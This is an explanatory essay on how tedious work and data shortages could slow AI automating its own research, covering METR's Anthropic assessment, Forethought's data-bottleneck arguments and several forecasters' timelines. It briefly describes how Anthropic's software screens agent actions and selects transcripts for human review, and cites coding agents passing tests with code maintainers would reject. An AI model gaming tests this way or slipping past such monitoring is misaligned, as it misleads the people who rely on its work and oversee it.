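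Outsiders now depend on what the companies let them see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier isn't conclusive either, since Anthropic also had more compute.

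### Checking, access and unwritten expertise

As agents take over writing and running code, checking what they produce becomes a larger share of the work. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who once spent four hours a week reviewing code would need 32 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. An engineer without that much time can read faster and miss more, or let another agent do some of the reading.

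Anthropic uses Claude both to write code and to review it, and tested the reviewer on past failures of its claude.ai service. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. That is useful, because the company's engineers had missed all of them, but the other two-thirds would still have reached customers. Kwa adds that if coding becomes fast enough, researchers may stop reading the code altogether, which would let it become even longer and harder to check later.

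Monitoring the agents' behaviour requires less human time so far. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of them, Mint reports. So a few people can oversee a large amount of routine activity, if the software selects the transcripts that most need human review.

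More agents would not help as much with work outside the laboratory. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company would then have 900 times as much mental labour. The researchers guessed that progress would be only two to 20 times faster, mostly because experiments would still wait for compute.

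The interviews took place in March 2024, and the five researchers came from the interviewers' own contacts, so the range is only a rough guess. The scenario is still useful because it shows what would remain if AI did nearly all the desk work. Besides the wait for compute, robotics and some scientific applications would still need real-world measurements, which arrive slowly however many agents are available to analyse them. People might also still have to maintain buildings and machines and meet outside partners. A hospital committee may take months to approve the use of its records, even if an agent fills in the forms in a minute.

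Unwritten expertise is harder to judge, because AI companies are unusually well placed to capture their own. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, partly because the companies have unmatched data on how their staff do it. Code reviews, failed runs and Slack arguments all leave records. Accountants, however, usually don't record why they distrust an invoice, and they may be unable to explain it, much as the specialists of the 1980s could not state the rules they followed.

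Tedious work is shrinking fastest in infrastructure and in the parts of data work that a program can score. A developer that wants its models to learn another profession still has to find people who know the work, persuade them or their employers to share it, and check what they provide. Agents can prepare the files and draft the tasks, so each new profession should take fewer hours of human work than the last. Most of the remaining work falls to people outside the company, who have their own jobs and may not want to help train a model that could replace them.

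## Would a shortage of data stop AI from accelerating its own development?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research and then improve AI software much faster than people could, at an increasing pace and without needing many more chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Each improvement in code, training methods or data would give the developer more or better artificial researchers to work on the next one. This cycle could be very quick because developers can use new software almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

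The acceleration could also fade, because each further improvement usually takes more research than the last. Forecasters use r for the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below it. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress.

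A shortage of data might make it harder for AI to accelerate its own development. Forethought's September 2026 article on data bottlenecks concludes that a shortage would slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration, and would probably not more than double the total time it takes.

### Three problems in three phases

Forethought divides the future into three phases. Developers first continue scaling up AI until it matches people at AI research. The explosion follows, inside data centres, and afterwards AI learns thousands of ordinary jobs. In each phase, developers could lack data quantity, quality or coverage:

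| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Already reduces the same gains | Developers may need new data for most parts of a researcher's job |
| Software intelligence explosion | No serious problem | Harder to improve beyond the best human level | New methods arrive with no human writing about them |
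| Wide deployment | – | – | AI lacks data on most jobs at first, but learns them quickly |

Forethought concedes the most about the first phase, which its article treats only briefly. Models have plenty of code to learn from but little that demonstrates research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If models keep learning little beyond the tasks they train on, a developer may have to record its researchers' screens or build practice tasks for almost every part of their work. Forethought accepts that this might significantly delay the automation of research. It is more confident in its conclusion about what happens once an explosion has begun. It dates that start from the point where a company's AIs working alone would achieve about as much as its human researchers working without modern AI.

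Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, expects a longer delay. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running an enormous computing cluster, and that much of this knowledge is unwritten. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering an AI's questions. Developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt wouldn't work, and they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such problems could add up to several years of delay.

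If each round takes four months to record and two more to train on and diagnose, a developer that succeeds on the fourth attempt has spent two years. But TSMC is a poor example for this phase, because a software explosion doesn't require better chips. An AI company studying its own researchers can watch where its models fail, ask a colleague what went wrong and try again the same week. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, so the first phase is at least under way.

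### When the human material runs out

At present, AI developers mostly collect data on what people already know. Forethought calls the best data obtainable this way the "human-quality ceiling". During an intelligence explosion, developers would need better data than people can supply, so AI would have to create it.

One way around a data shortage is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, train the next model to reach the same answer quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go roughly like this, by playing against itself. It also helps that some problems are easier to set than to solve. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large prime numbers and give a model the product to factor.

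In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can stop improving or get worse. They add that using more compute to find and keep the best output may avoid this, in which case a shortage of data would slow progress but not stop it.

Forethought expects a one-time slowdown in AI progress when data passes the human ceiling. The slowdown may be small, because data in many areas has been approaching that ceiling for some time, and software progress plausibly hasn't slowed.

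The other problem is that training data would not cover the methods AI invents. Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, none of that material will exist yet. The AI could write a paper about its invention, but one paper is far too little for a model that needs many examples to learn. The model might therefore be worse than human researchers at using AI's new methods, even if it matches them on existing ones.

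Forethought uses the term "paradigm tax" for the effort needed to close this gap. A developer could close it by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer. The developer could also avoid the tax by not using promising new methods, but that would slow progress too.

The main argument that neither problem would stop the acceleration is that both make every step harder by about the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before:

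| Step | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | The handicap doubles at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 18 months |
| Total | 22.5 months | 33.75 months | 72 months |

If a data shortage slows every step by the same factor, the four steps take 50% longer in total, but each is still twice as fast as the last. If that factor doubles with each step, the steps stop getting faster.

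The handicap could grow because each generation of AI may be harder to grade than the one before. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Once AI surpasses people, developers can't compare its answers with human ones, and nobody yet knows how to reliably score general ability at that level. Without reliable scores, they write, self-improvement may stall or even go backwards. The handicap could also shrink. If AI finds a way to learn a new method from a few papers, the paradigm tax will disappear, and the developer will only have been delayed.

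Forethought also assumes that AI can keep improving data, but that doing so will take more resources. Losing data as a source of progress altogether would be worse. Forecasters estimate r from past software progress, and data probably accounts for a large part of that progress. If half of the past doublings came from human-made data and AI could find no substitute for it, r would fall by half, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.6 to 0.95, and progress would fade.

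Forethought does the same calculation for chips. Some new methods help only in larger training runs, so software progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed fixed. Forethought says this slowdown could "very plausibly" block an intelligence explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute.

### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating on its own. In its model, AI's capability depends on algorithms, training compute and data, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. If algorithms and compute can't easily substitute for data, a shortage of data weakens this feedback loop.

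They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

a × b × 6.5 > 1.

Here a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so a is 1. The 6.5 is the number of index points a model gains when its training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. Finally, b is how much research effort increases with each extra point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

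Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave its engineers little measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have made them about nine times as productive.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, which strengthens the case that progress is not accelerating now. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been increasing.

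The result also depends on how one counts data. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency covers only pre-training, while Anson Ho's tenfold estimate also counts post-training. With Ho's figure, *a* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed.

Ho's tenfold gain does not show that the explosion has started. Much of it probably came from data that people produced, and if people have to keep producing that data, this part of the gain comes from outside the loop. Research effort has also grown faster lately, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

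The supply of data could also grow, because more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more experts and practice tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web text to be a one-time gain, but think developers could expand the supply of post-training data and automate some of the work. They found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so nobody outside the laboratories can say how quickly the supply responds.

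### Learning from fewer examples

If AI needed millions of recorded examples of every job, collecting them could take decades. Forethought argues that AI would first use an intelligence explosion to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, so nobody would have to teach it those jobs with today's methods. Forethought's Tom Davidson makes much the same argument in Transformer.

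Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, shows how far current models are from that. By adulthood, a person has heard and read roughly 200 million tokens of language. A leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, so the ratio is somewhere between 50,000 and about a million. Larger models learn more from each example, but size alone can't close the gap. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error as

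E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants. Making N infinite removes only the middle term. With constants from a well-known DeepMind study, an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data as an ordinary one to predict equally well.

Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly added more and better data, and that models will keep needing huge numbers of expert trajectories in every field. Forethought is also unsure how much more efficient training has become. This uncertainty weakens its argument that the quantity of data wouldn't be a problem during an intelligence explosion, because Forethought describes software progress as getting the same abilities from less compute and less data.

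Forethought still expects an efficient method to emerge, since humans prove that one is possible. It might come from new training algorithms, better synthetic data or an entirely new design. AI might also learn on the job without retraining, as models already do to a small extent when given examples in a prompt.

Developers would design such a method mainly on digital tasks, so it might not work as well on other tasks. According to the article, however, learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both games. The Transformer was designed for text and also worked for images, sound and robot control. Developers could perfect a learning method on maths and code, then test whether it quickly learns an online game, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. If it coped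 with all of these, ordinary office work would be a fairly small step.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes the opposing case. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most jobs nobody has data to practise on. The web is full of advice about the board game Dominion, and Claude can write well about it, but Reed finds that Claude isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the code on the web is the work itself. In most other fields, even a very efficient learner would lack the data it needs.

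Reed doesn't think simulation can replace the missing data, because an AI in a data centre can't tell whether it is improving at a job it has never done, and may just get better at its own tests. He compares this to coding agents that pass a project's tests with code its maintainers would reject. He adds that some information, such as whether customers will buy a product, doesn't exist until people act. He concludes that AI will need slow and expensive practice in the real economy before it becomes superhuman at most things. He calls his essay bombastic and says his claim about what data AI companies hold is partly a guess.

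Both sides appeal to evolution. Forethought points out that human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, not for physics, and yet people learned physics. Reed answers that evolution tested brains on a wide range of real problems. Patel adds that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, too small to store what a trained model stores, so evolution probably produced good rules for learning rather than the knowledge itself. That makes a compact, efficient learning algorithm more plausible, but it doesn't show that AI could find one without evolution's long contact with the physical world.

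Reed's essay is more convincing about ordinary jobs than about AI research. An AI company has real research problems on its own computers, and an agent can often change a training program and see within hours whether the result is better. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow that the abilities that improve algorithms could accelerate while the broader abilities that matter to the economy do not, and they consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might still lead to broad acceleration if AI researchers found a much more efficient way to learn.

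The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI that still needs enormous amounts of data, and works mostly on digital tasks, can discover how to learn from very little. Patel raises nearly the same question but leaves it for a later essay. If such AI can, the lack of data on ordinary jobs would delay progress by months. If it can't, developers will have to keep paying to train AI in one skill at a time. Transformer puts the sceptics' timeline at perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more, and notes that the two sides disagree mostly about when AI will transform the world.

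### A thousand people with cameras

Even an efficient learner needs some examples. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, and says this would give AI 300 years' worth of experience within four months. That is about right, since 1,000 people working for a third of a year adds up to 333 working years, or about 670,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. But Patel says that millions of hours of robot demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. The recordings would be plentiful only for an AI that learns far more efficiently than today's.

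The recordings would also be short. A thousand separate four-month recordings would cover about as much working time as eight careers, but they would contain far fewer promotions, recessions and results of old decisions. An engineer, for example, may learn only years later that a bridge has a design fault. A problem that comes up once in 1,000 working years would have about a 28% chance of appearing in the recordings.

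Cameras also don't record people's reasons for acting. Genewein and colleagues warn that a model that learns to act by watching others can draw false conclusions from its own actions. Suppose a bank employee approves a loan after a reassuring phone call that nobody recorded. A model that copies her learns that approved borrowers tend to be sound. When it later approves a loan, it may treat its approval as evidence that the borrower is sound, even though nobody has made the call.

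Narration and follow-up questions would help, which is why Reed included them in his TSMC example. Forethought expects AI to learn the most specialised roles as an apprentice would, by shadowing the person who does them. That takes longer than four months of recording, particularly where a beginner's mistakes are dangerous.

### Whether firms will share their data

The recording plan also assumes that everyone will cooperate. Many companies depend on data their competitors don't have, and if they let an AI company train on it, those competitors could end up using the resulting model. Companies that sell AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

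Forethought thinks an AI company could get private data by paying enough for it. Suppose a manufacturer expects its private records to bring in $1 billion of future profit, and an AI company could earn $5 billion by using them across the industry. Any price between the two leaves both better off. The manufacturer might still hold out for more, or its chief executive might prefer to keep running the business. Holding out works best for a firm like TSMC, which has few comparable rivals. If five similar firms have much the same records, each has a reason to sell before the others do.

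An AI company could also agree to keep a firm's data private by training a separate model on its records and letting only that firm use it. Forethought finds this the more convincing answer, although AI would learn more slowly than if firms pooled their data. The firm would also have to trust the AI company to keep its word, and its employees might refuse to help train their replacement. Distrust between departments, which Sarah Constantin encountered at Palantir, would be another obstacle, because someone would still have to release the records.

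Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more bargaining power than they realise, and he wants them to use it. Europe, for example, has few leading AI developers but a long industrial history and the records from it. He also suggests that AI companies might avoid negotiating by entering an industry and collecting data from their own operations. That would take time and a lot of money, because they would have to build or buy the business first.

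Competition might eventually change the minds of firms that refuse. Once one company in an industry cuts its costs with AI, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion. Public hospitals and tax offices don't lose customers to rivals, so they could refuse for much longer.

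## How do individual forecasters allow for tedious work?

In November 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the kind people do entirely on a computer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, meaning he thought it equally likely to happen before or after that. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, said 13 years, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said 40. All three expected tedious work to cause delays, and spent part of a three-hour written debate on how much time to allow for them.

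### What the three expected

Kokotajlo used to assume that if there was a fast way to build very capable AI, at least one laboratory would pursue it with enthusiasm. He had recently come to think this was a mistake, partly an example of the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take. He said the bottleneck over the next five years might well be "schlep & conviction on the part of the labs" rather than compute.

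He kept his short forecast anyway, because he thought schlep would delay progress by only a few years and AI would take over much of it. He argued that around the time AI could do a remote engineer's job, it could also do most of the work of fitting itself into that job. Laboratories would benefit first, since a tool for their own staff doesn't have to suit ordinary customers. This argument applies mainly to the schlep that remains once AI is about as good as an engineer. People would still have to do most of the schlep before then, during the period his four-year forecast covered.

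A commenter suggested a way to test how much of AI's small economic effect was due to schlep, the tedious work of turning models into products. If schlep were the only obstacle, some lab should already have shown AI completing a substantial software project under favorable conditions. Kokotajlo agreed that the models of 2023 could not replace most remote workers, even after a century of such work. He claimed only that they could be producing at least ten times as much economic value. Schlep could explain why there were so few good products, but not why the models lacked certain abilities.

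Cotra expected more tedious work than Kokotajlo did, partly because the AI products of 2023 were only about as good as she had pictured for 2021. She put this delay down to how much detail reality contains. She also said the models were poor at learning something new from a few examples and failed on strange or deliberately misleading inputs. She thought engineers could work around both weaknesses, but only with more effort or larger models, and the rare cases that held up self-driving cars had needed both more effort and larger models.

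She compared the first AI engineers to grizzly bears, which catch salmon by instinct. The engineers would be very good at the coding they had trained for but have awkward gaps in their other skills. A laboratory would have to reorganise its work around them before they made research ten times faster.

Cotra also pointed out that a four-year forecast leaves little room for good surprises, so any doubt about learning, robustness or schlep makes a longer wait more likely. When another participant asked why the same didn't apply to a 20-year forecast, she said there were many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes happening in 20 years than in four.

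Erdil expected "a boring process of engineering that gradually irons out the kinks", along with better chips and algorithms. In his median scenario, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and a single laboratory might earn $30 billion a year within ten. AI would still lose track of long chains of reasoning and struggle to debug complicated code. Kokotajlo asked why this engineering should last 30 years beyond 2030, rather than three or 300. Erdil said he couldn't easily justify the number and was giving the odds at which he would bet. He saw a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years.

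Most of Erdil's 40 years therefore reflects doubt about compute-based models rather than an estimate of schlep. He gave even odds that these models, which Cotra and Kokotajlo relied on, captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra's timeline for AI that can do remote jobs. If they didn't, he saw no clear route to such AI and fell back on much longer timescales.

### Adding years or multiplying them

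Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the saying that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for the law itself. Kokotajlo suggested that they disagreed about how to correct for it, and said he would add about three years. Erdil said he would multiply the expected time, as he would in any other forecast, unless he had a strong reason specific to the subject not to.

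| Original forecast | Add three years | Double it | Triple it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 20 years | 30 years |

Kokotajlo's rule of adding three years is not especially optimistic when applied to short forecasts. It extends a two-year forecast to five years, while doubling extends it to four. The two corrections agree for a three-year forecast, and doubling adds more to longer ones.

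Kokotajlo argued that Hofstadter's law applies when somebody imagines a series of steps and guesses how long they will take, but not when somebody extends a measured trend. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to allow for projects running late. He thought the shortest AI forecasts mostly came from imagining steps, while the longer ones mostly extended trends.

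In practice he did multiply the time his plans would take. He could easily imagine AI automating remote work by 2025, two years away, so he doubled the two years and got 2027. He later told a critic that he might accept doubling or tripling a plan. If somebody persuaded him to multiply by ten, he would drop the plan and forecast from the trend graphs instead.

### Whether a trend already includes the work

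A trend in AI progress already reflects the tedious work that went into it. METR's time horizons lengthened while engineers were restarting crashed training runs, buying practice tasks and repairing faulty scorers. The trend can continue if each doubling keeps needing the same amount of this work, or if the supply of workers and AI agents grows as fast as the need. Moore's law, for example, held for decades because research effort grew about eighteenfold. If either condition holds, a forecaster who adds extra years for tedious work would be counting it twice.

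A trend becomes a poor guide if the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the capacity to do it. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and each further one needs 50% more work while capacity grows by only 20%. Each doubling then takes a quarter longer than the last, so five would take 33 months instead of 20, and ten would take 133 instead of 40. A forecaster who assumed four months per doubling would have to add 13 months or multiply by 1.6 to correct the forecast for five doublings, but add 93 months or multiply by 3.3 for ten, so neither a fixed delay nor a fixed multiplier would work for both.

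A trend also doesn't account for differences between what people measured and what they want to forecast. Even if AI learns to do tidy, automatically scored tasks on schedule, a company may need another year or two to make it useful in a messy job. Kokotajlo's point about Moore's law doesn't cover that extra time, so forecasters have to estimate it separately.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Kokotajlo was the lead author of AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland, who worked on it with him, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate the remaining work directly, with forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

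By their definition, a superhuman coder can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its compute.

For the "benchmarks and gaps" method, the forecasters began with RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that software can score. They extended the trend in scores until AI did about as well as the best people could in eight hours, which the basic curve put in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress each gap would take at the pace of 2024. Finally, they shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way. These were their median estimates, in months:

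| What AI would still have to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learn the particular work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
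| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are approximate, because medians of lopsided ranges don't add up exactly. The "Anything else" row, which is the allowance for Hofstadter's law, makes up 13% of Lifland's sum, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. If Lifland had doubled his planned time, as Kokotajlo did in 2023, that row would be 37 months instead of 5.5.

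*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why FutureSearch allowed more time. Its forecasters thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication, because engineers on a real project have to agree with their teammates about what matters. They also expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic used about fiftyfold.

The table has no separate row for data work. Jurkovic allowed only 0.4 months, or about 12 days, for AI to learn the particular work of AI companies, because he thought it was easy to adapt a capable model to a company's tasks. FutureSearch's forecasters were less sure about large codebases. They wrote that if AI needed synthetic training data for them, generating it could be "a huge challenge".

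Most of the data work is implicit in the first row, which depends on how quickly time horizons grow. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, ten doublings would take 45, 29 or 72 months respectively. A growing burden of tedious work belongs in the last case. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland thought doublings were over four times as likely to speed up as to slow down.

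The ranges around the medians include much longer delays. Lifland's 80% range for working without tests or detailed instructions ran from less than a month to 45 months. After he revised the method in May 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was March 2030, with an 80% range from early 2026 to 2095. That range includes a stall lasting decades, though he thought this unlikely.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. Someone replies on the same page that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepts that the warning has some merit, since people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

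Another critic thought the method was inherently biased. Developers improve fastest at what they can measure, and a gap is by definition something they don't measure well, so progress on benchmarks will make the gaps look easier to close than they are. Someone replied that a laboratory short of engineering time may be right to automate the measurable work first and use the time it saves on the rest. That could shorten the delay, but it wouldn't remove the bias in the forecast.

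The forecast also had errors. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported that a bug in their code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The bug changed the median date by about nine months, which is more than Lifland's whole allowance for unforeseen problems. Lifland also found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Without it, his estimate for that row would have been between 0.7 and 1.9 years instead of 6.9 months.

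### Turning difficulty into time

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method. They extended METR's trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, so their allowance for messy work depended on how long a horizon they required. Lifland guessed that the AI would need to complete real projects that take the best people six months. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often neither the best in their field nor familiar with the code.

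Ten years is 20 times six months. If time horizons double at a steady rate, making the requirement k times longer adds

extra time = doubling time × log₂ k.

With k at 20 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's allowance for tedious work is about 19 months. If he had underestimated the messiness of the work tenfold, he would need to add another 15 months. Even a horizon of 1,200 years, the top of his 80% range, would add only 31 months.

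This calculation gives some support to Kokotajlo's habit of adding a few years. When progress is exponential, multiplying the difficulty by a given factor adds a fixed number of doublings, and so a fixed delay if the doublings keep coming at the same pace. But if tedious work makes each doubling slower than the last, the delay is longer, because the extra doublings come at the end, when they take longest.

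### Missing records of long projects

Soon after AI 2027 appeared, a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that it had overlooked a shortage of data. A superhuman coder would have to keep track of a project lasting months. The critic estimated that six months of research papers, code, experimental results and comments from colleagues would come to about 2.4 million tokens, or perhaps one million after summarising. Models of the time could accept that much text but became much less accurate as the input got longer.

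The critic accepted that summarising and looking things up should be enough in principle, since people get by with small working memories. But the critic argued that to learn what to summarise and when to look something up, a model needs complete records of long projects, including the drafts, failed attempts and feedback. Almost no such records are public, and a model that can't do the work can't produce good synthetic ones, so people would have to make them by hand.

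The critic built a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity to show the range of results, and concluded that the delay could be anywhere from a few years to several decades. The range is so wide because the delay depends on how many records of long tasks a developer needs. In AI 2027, according to the critic, companies pay 20,000 people to record themselves doing such tasks. If each person records a six-month project, a developer gets 20,000 records every six months. The delay is then six months if the developer needs 20,000 records, two and a half years if it needs 100,000, and 25 years if it needs a million.

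Nobody knows how many records a developer would need, so a simulation can only reproduce the uncertainty in its author's guesses. The developer could also speed up the work by hiring more people. At $100 an hour, a record of six months' work costs about $100,000, so a million would cost $100 billion. That is a lot even for this industry, but ten times as many workers could make them in two and a half years instead of 25.

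The argument depends mainly on the assumption that AI can't learn to do long tasks by training on shorter ones. The critic says that expecting this is like training a model on three-word phrases and expecting it to write paragraphs. Lifland thought AI quite possibly could learn this way, because long projects consist largely of shorter pieces of work, and going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks. In 2023 Kokotajlo had likewise expected that training mostly on short tasks, with a few long ones added, would be enough after a few years of tinkering.

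Reinforcement learning doesn't need such records, but feedback is slow on long projects. A developer can run 64 attempts at once, but if each takes a week, the developer still has to wait a week to find out whether any worked.

Time horizons have kept growing since then, which suggests that AI systems can learn some of what they need for longer tasks from shorter ones. But even the nearly five hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 is far short of six months, so the critic could be right about the longest projects. For now, the case for a delay of decades depends on combining several pessimistic guesses.

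### Steve Newman's slow scenario

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman described the slowest progress he could make a good case for, excluding catastrophes and deliberate pauses. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

In Newman's slow scenario, good new training data becomes too hard to find and larger models become too expensive to justify. AI keeps improving at tasks with clear right answers, but developers can't extend the training to messier ones. Amdahl's law then limits researchers to working about twice as fast. Training also gets more complicated with each new model, so budget increases yield less progress. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not transformed the world.

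Tedious work is only part of the obstacle in this scenario. Newman thinks AI agents would also need new ideas as important as the Transformer, and that such ideas arrive only every few years, so a laboratory would have to wait for them even if it had unlimited staff for the tedious work.

Newman's fast scenario begins with synthetic data working well. Compute can then substitute for both data and researchers, which removes the bottleneck much as a high σ does in the CES formula. Even so, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs. He counted only one major advance in the two years from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o3, and he thought AGI needed several more.

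Newman listed signs that would distinguish the scenarios, including widespread use of agents for long tasks, rising spending on data centres, and progress on work without clear answers. The results are mixed. Agents write most of Anthropic's code, which is hard to reconcile with his slow scenario's prediction that agents would mostly disappoint until after 2030. But as of August 2026, Anthropic still didn't believe that AI had doubled the company's pace of research, so that part of the slow scenario has been right so far.

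### How the forecasters changed their minds

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil returned to their debate around the start of 2025, by which time Cotra had shortened her forecast substantially. In late 2023 and early 2024, she had helped fund tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to need two or three years to reach the top scores, but they seemed likely to do it in 12 to 18 months. People she knew also found agents useful in practice.

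Another commenter doubted that agents were that good. In a government test using one collection of cybersecurity tasks, the models had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that an ordinary professional might need hours. The commenters didn't settle the matter, so Cotra's comparison with human working time may be too generous to the agents.

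Cotra had also expected an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping before agents could handle hour-long coding tasks. At the start of 2025, no such assistant worked well enough for her to use. She said that if both the assistants and the faster test results had arrived, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. She treated the lack of assistants as some evidence for a longer wait, though she mostly deferred to colleagues who thought it mattered little.

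In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive around the beginning of 2026, a year or two before AI far beyond human ability. He also expected AI to become useful for AI research sooner than for most other work. Programmers were already getting much more from agents than other people were, which fits his view. One commenter estimated that unreliability would delay AI's effects on the world by at most ten or twenty years, and another estimated one to five.

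Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was still 2027. Agents had done better on the important tests than he expected, but new foundation models were arriving more slowly. Erdil cut his median for automating remote work from 40 years to 30. AI companies' revenue was growing so fast that one might reach $30 billion a year around 2026, and he had allowed ten years for that. But agents were improving at staying coherent over long tasks only about as fast as he had expected, so he didn't cut his forecast by half or more.

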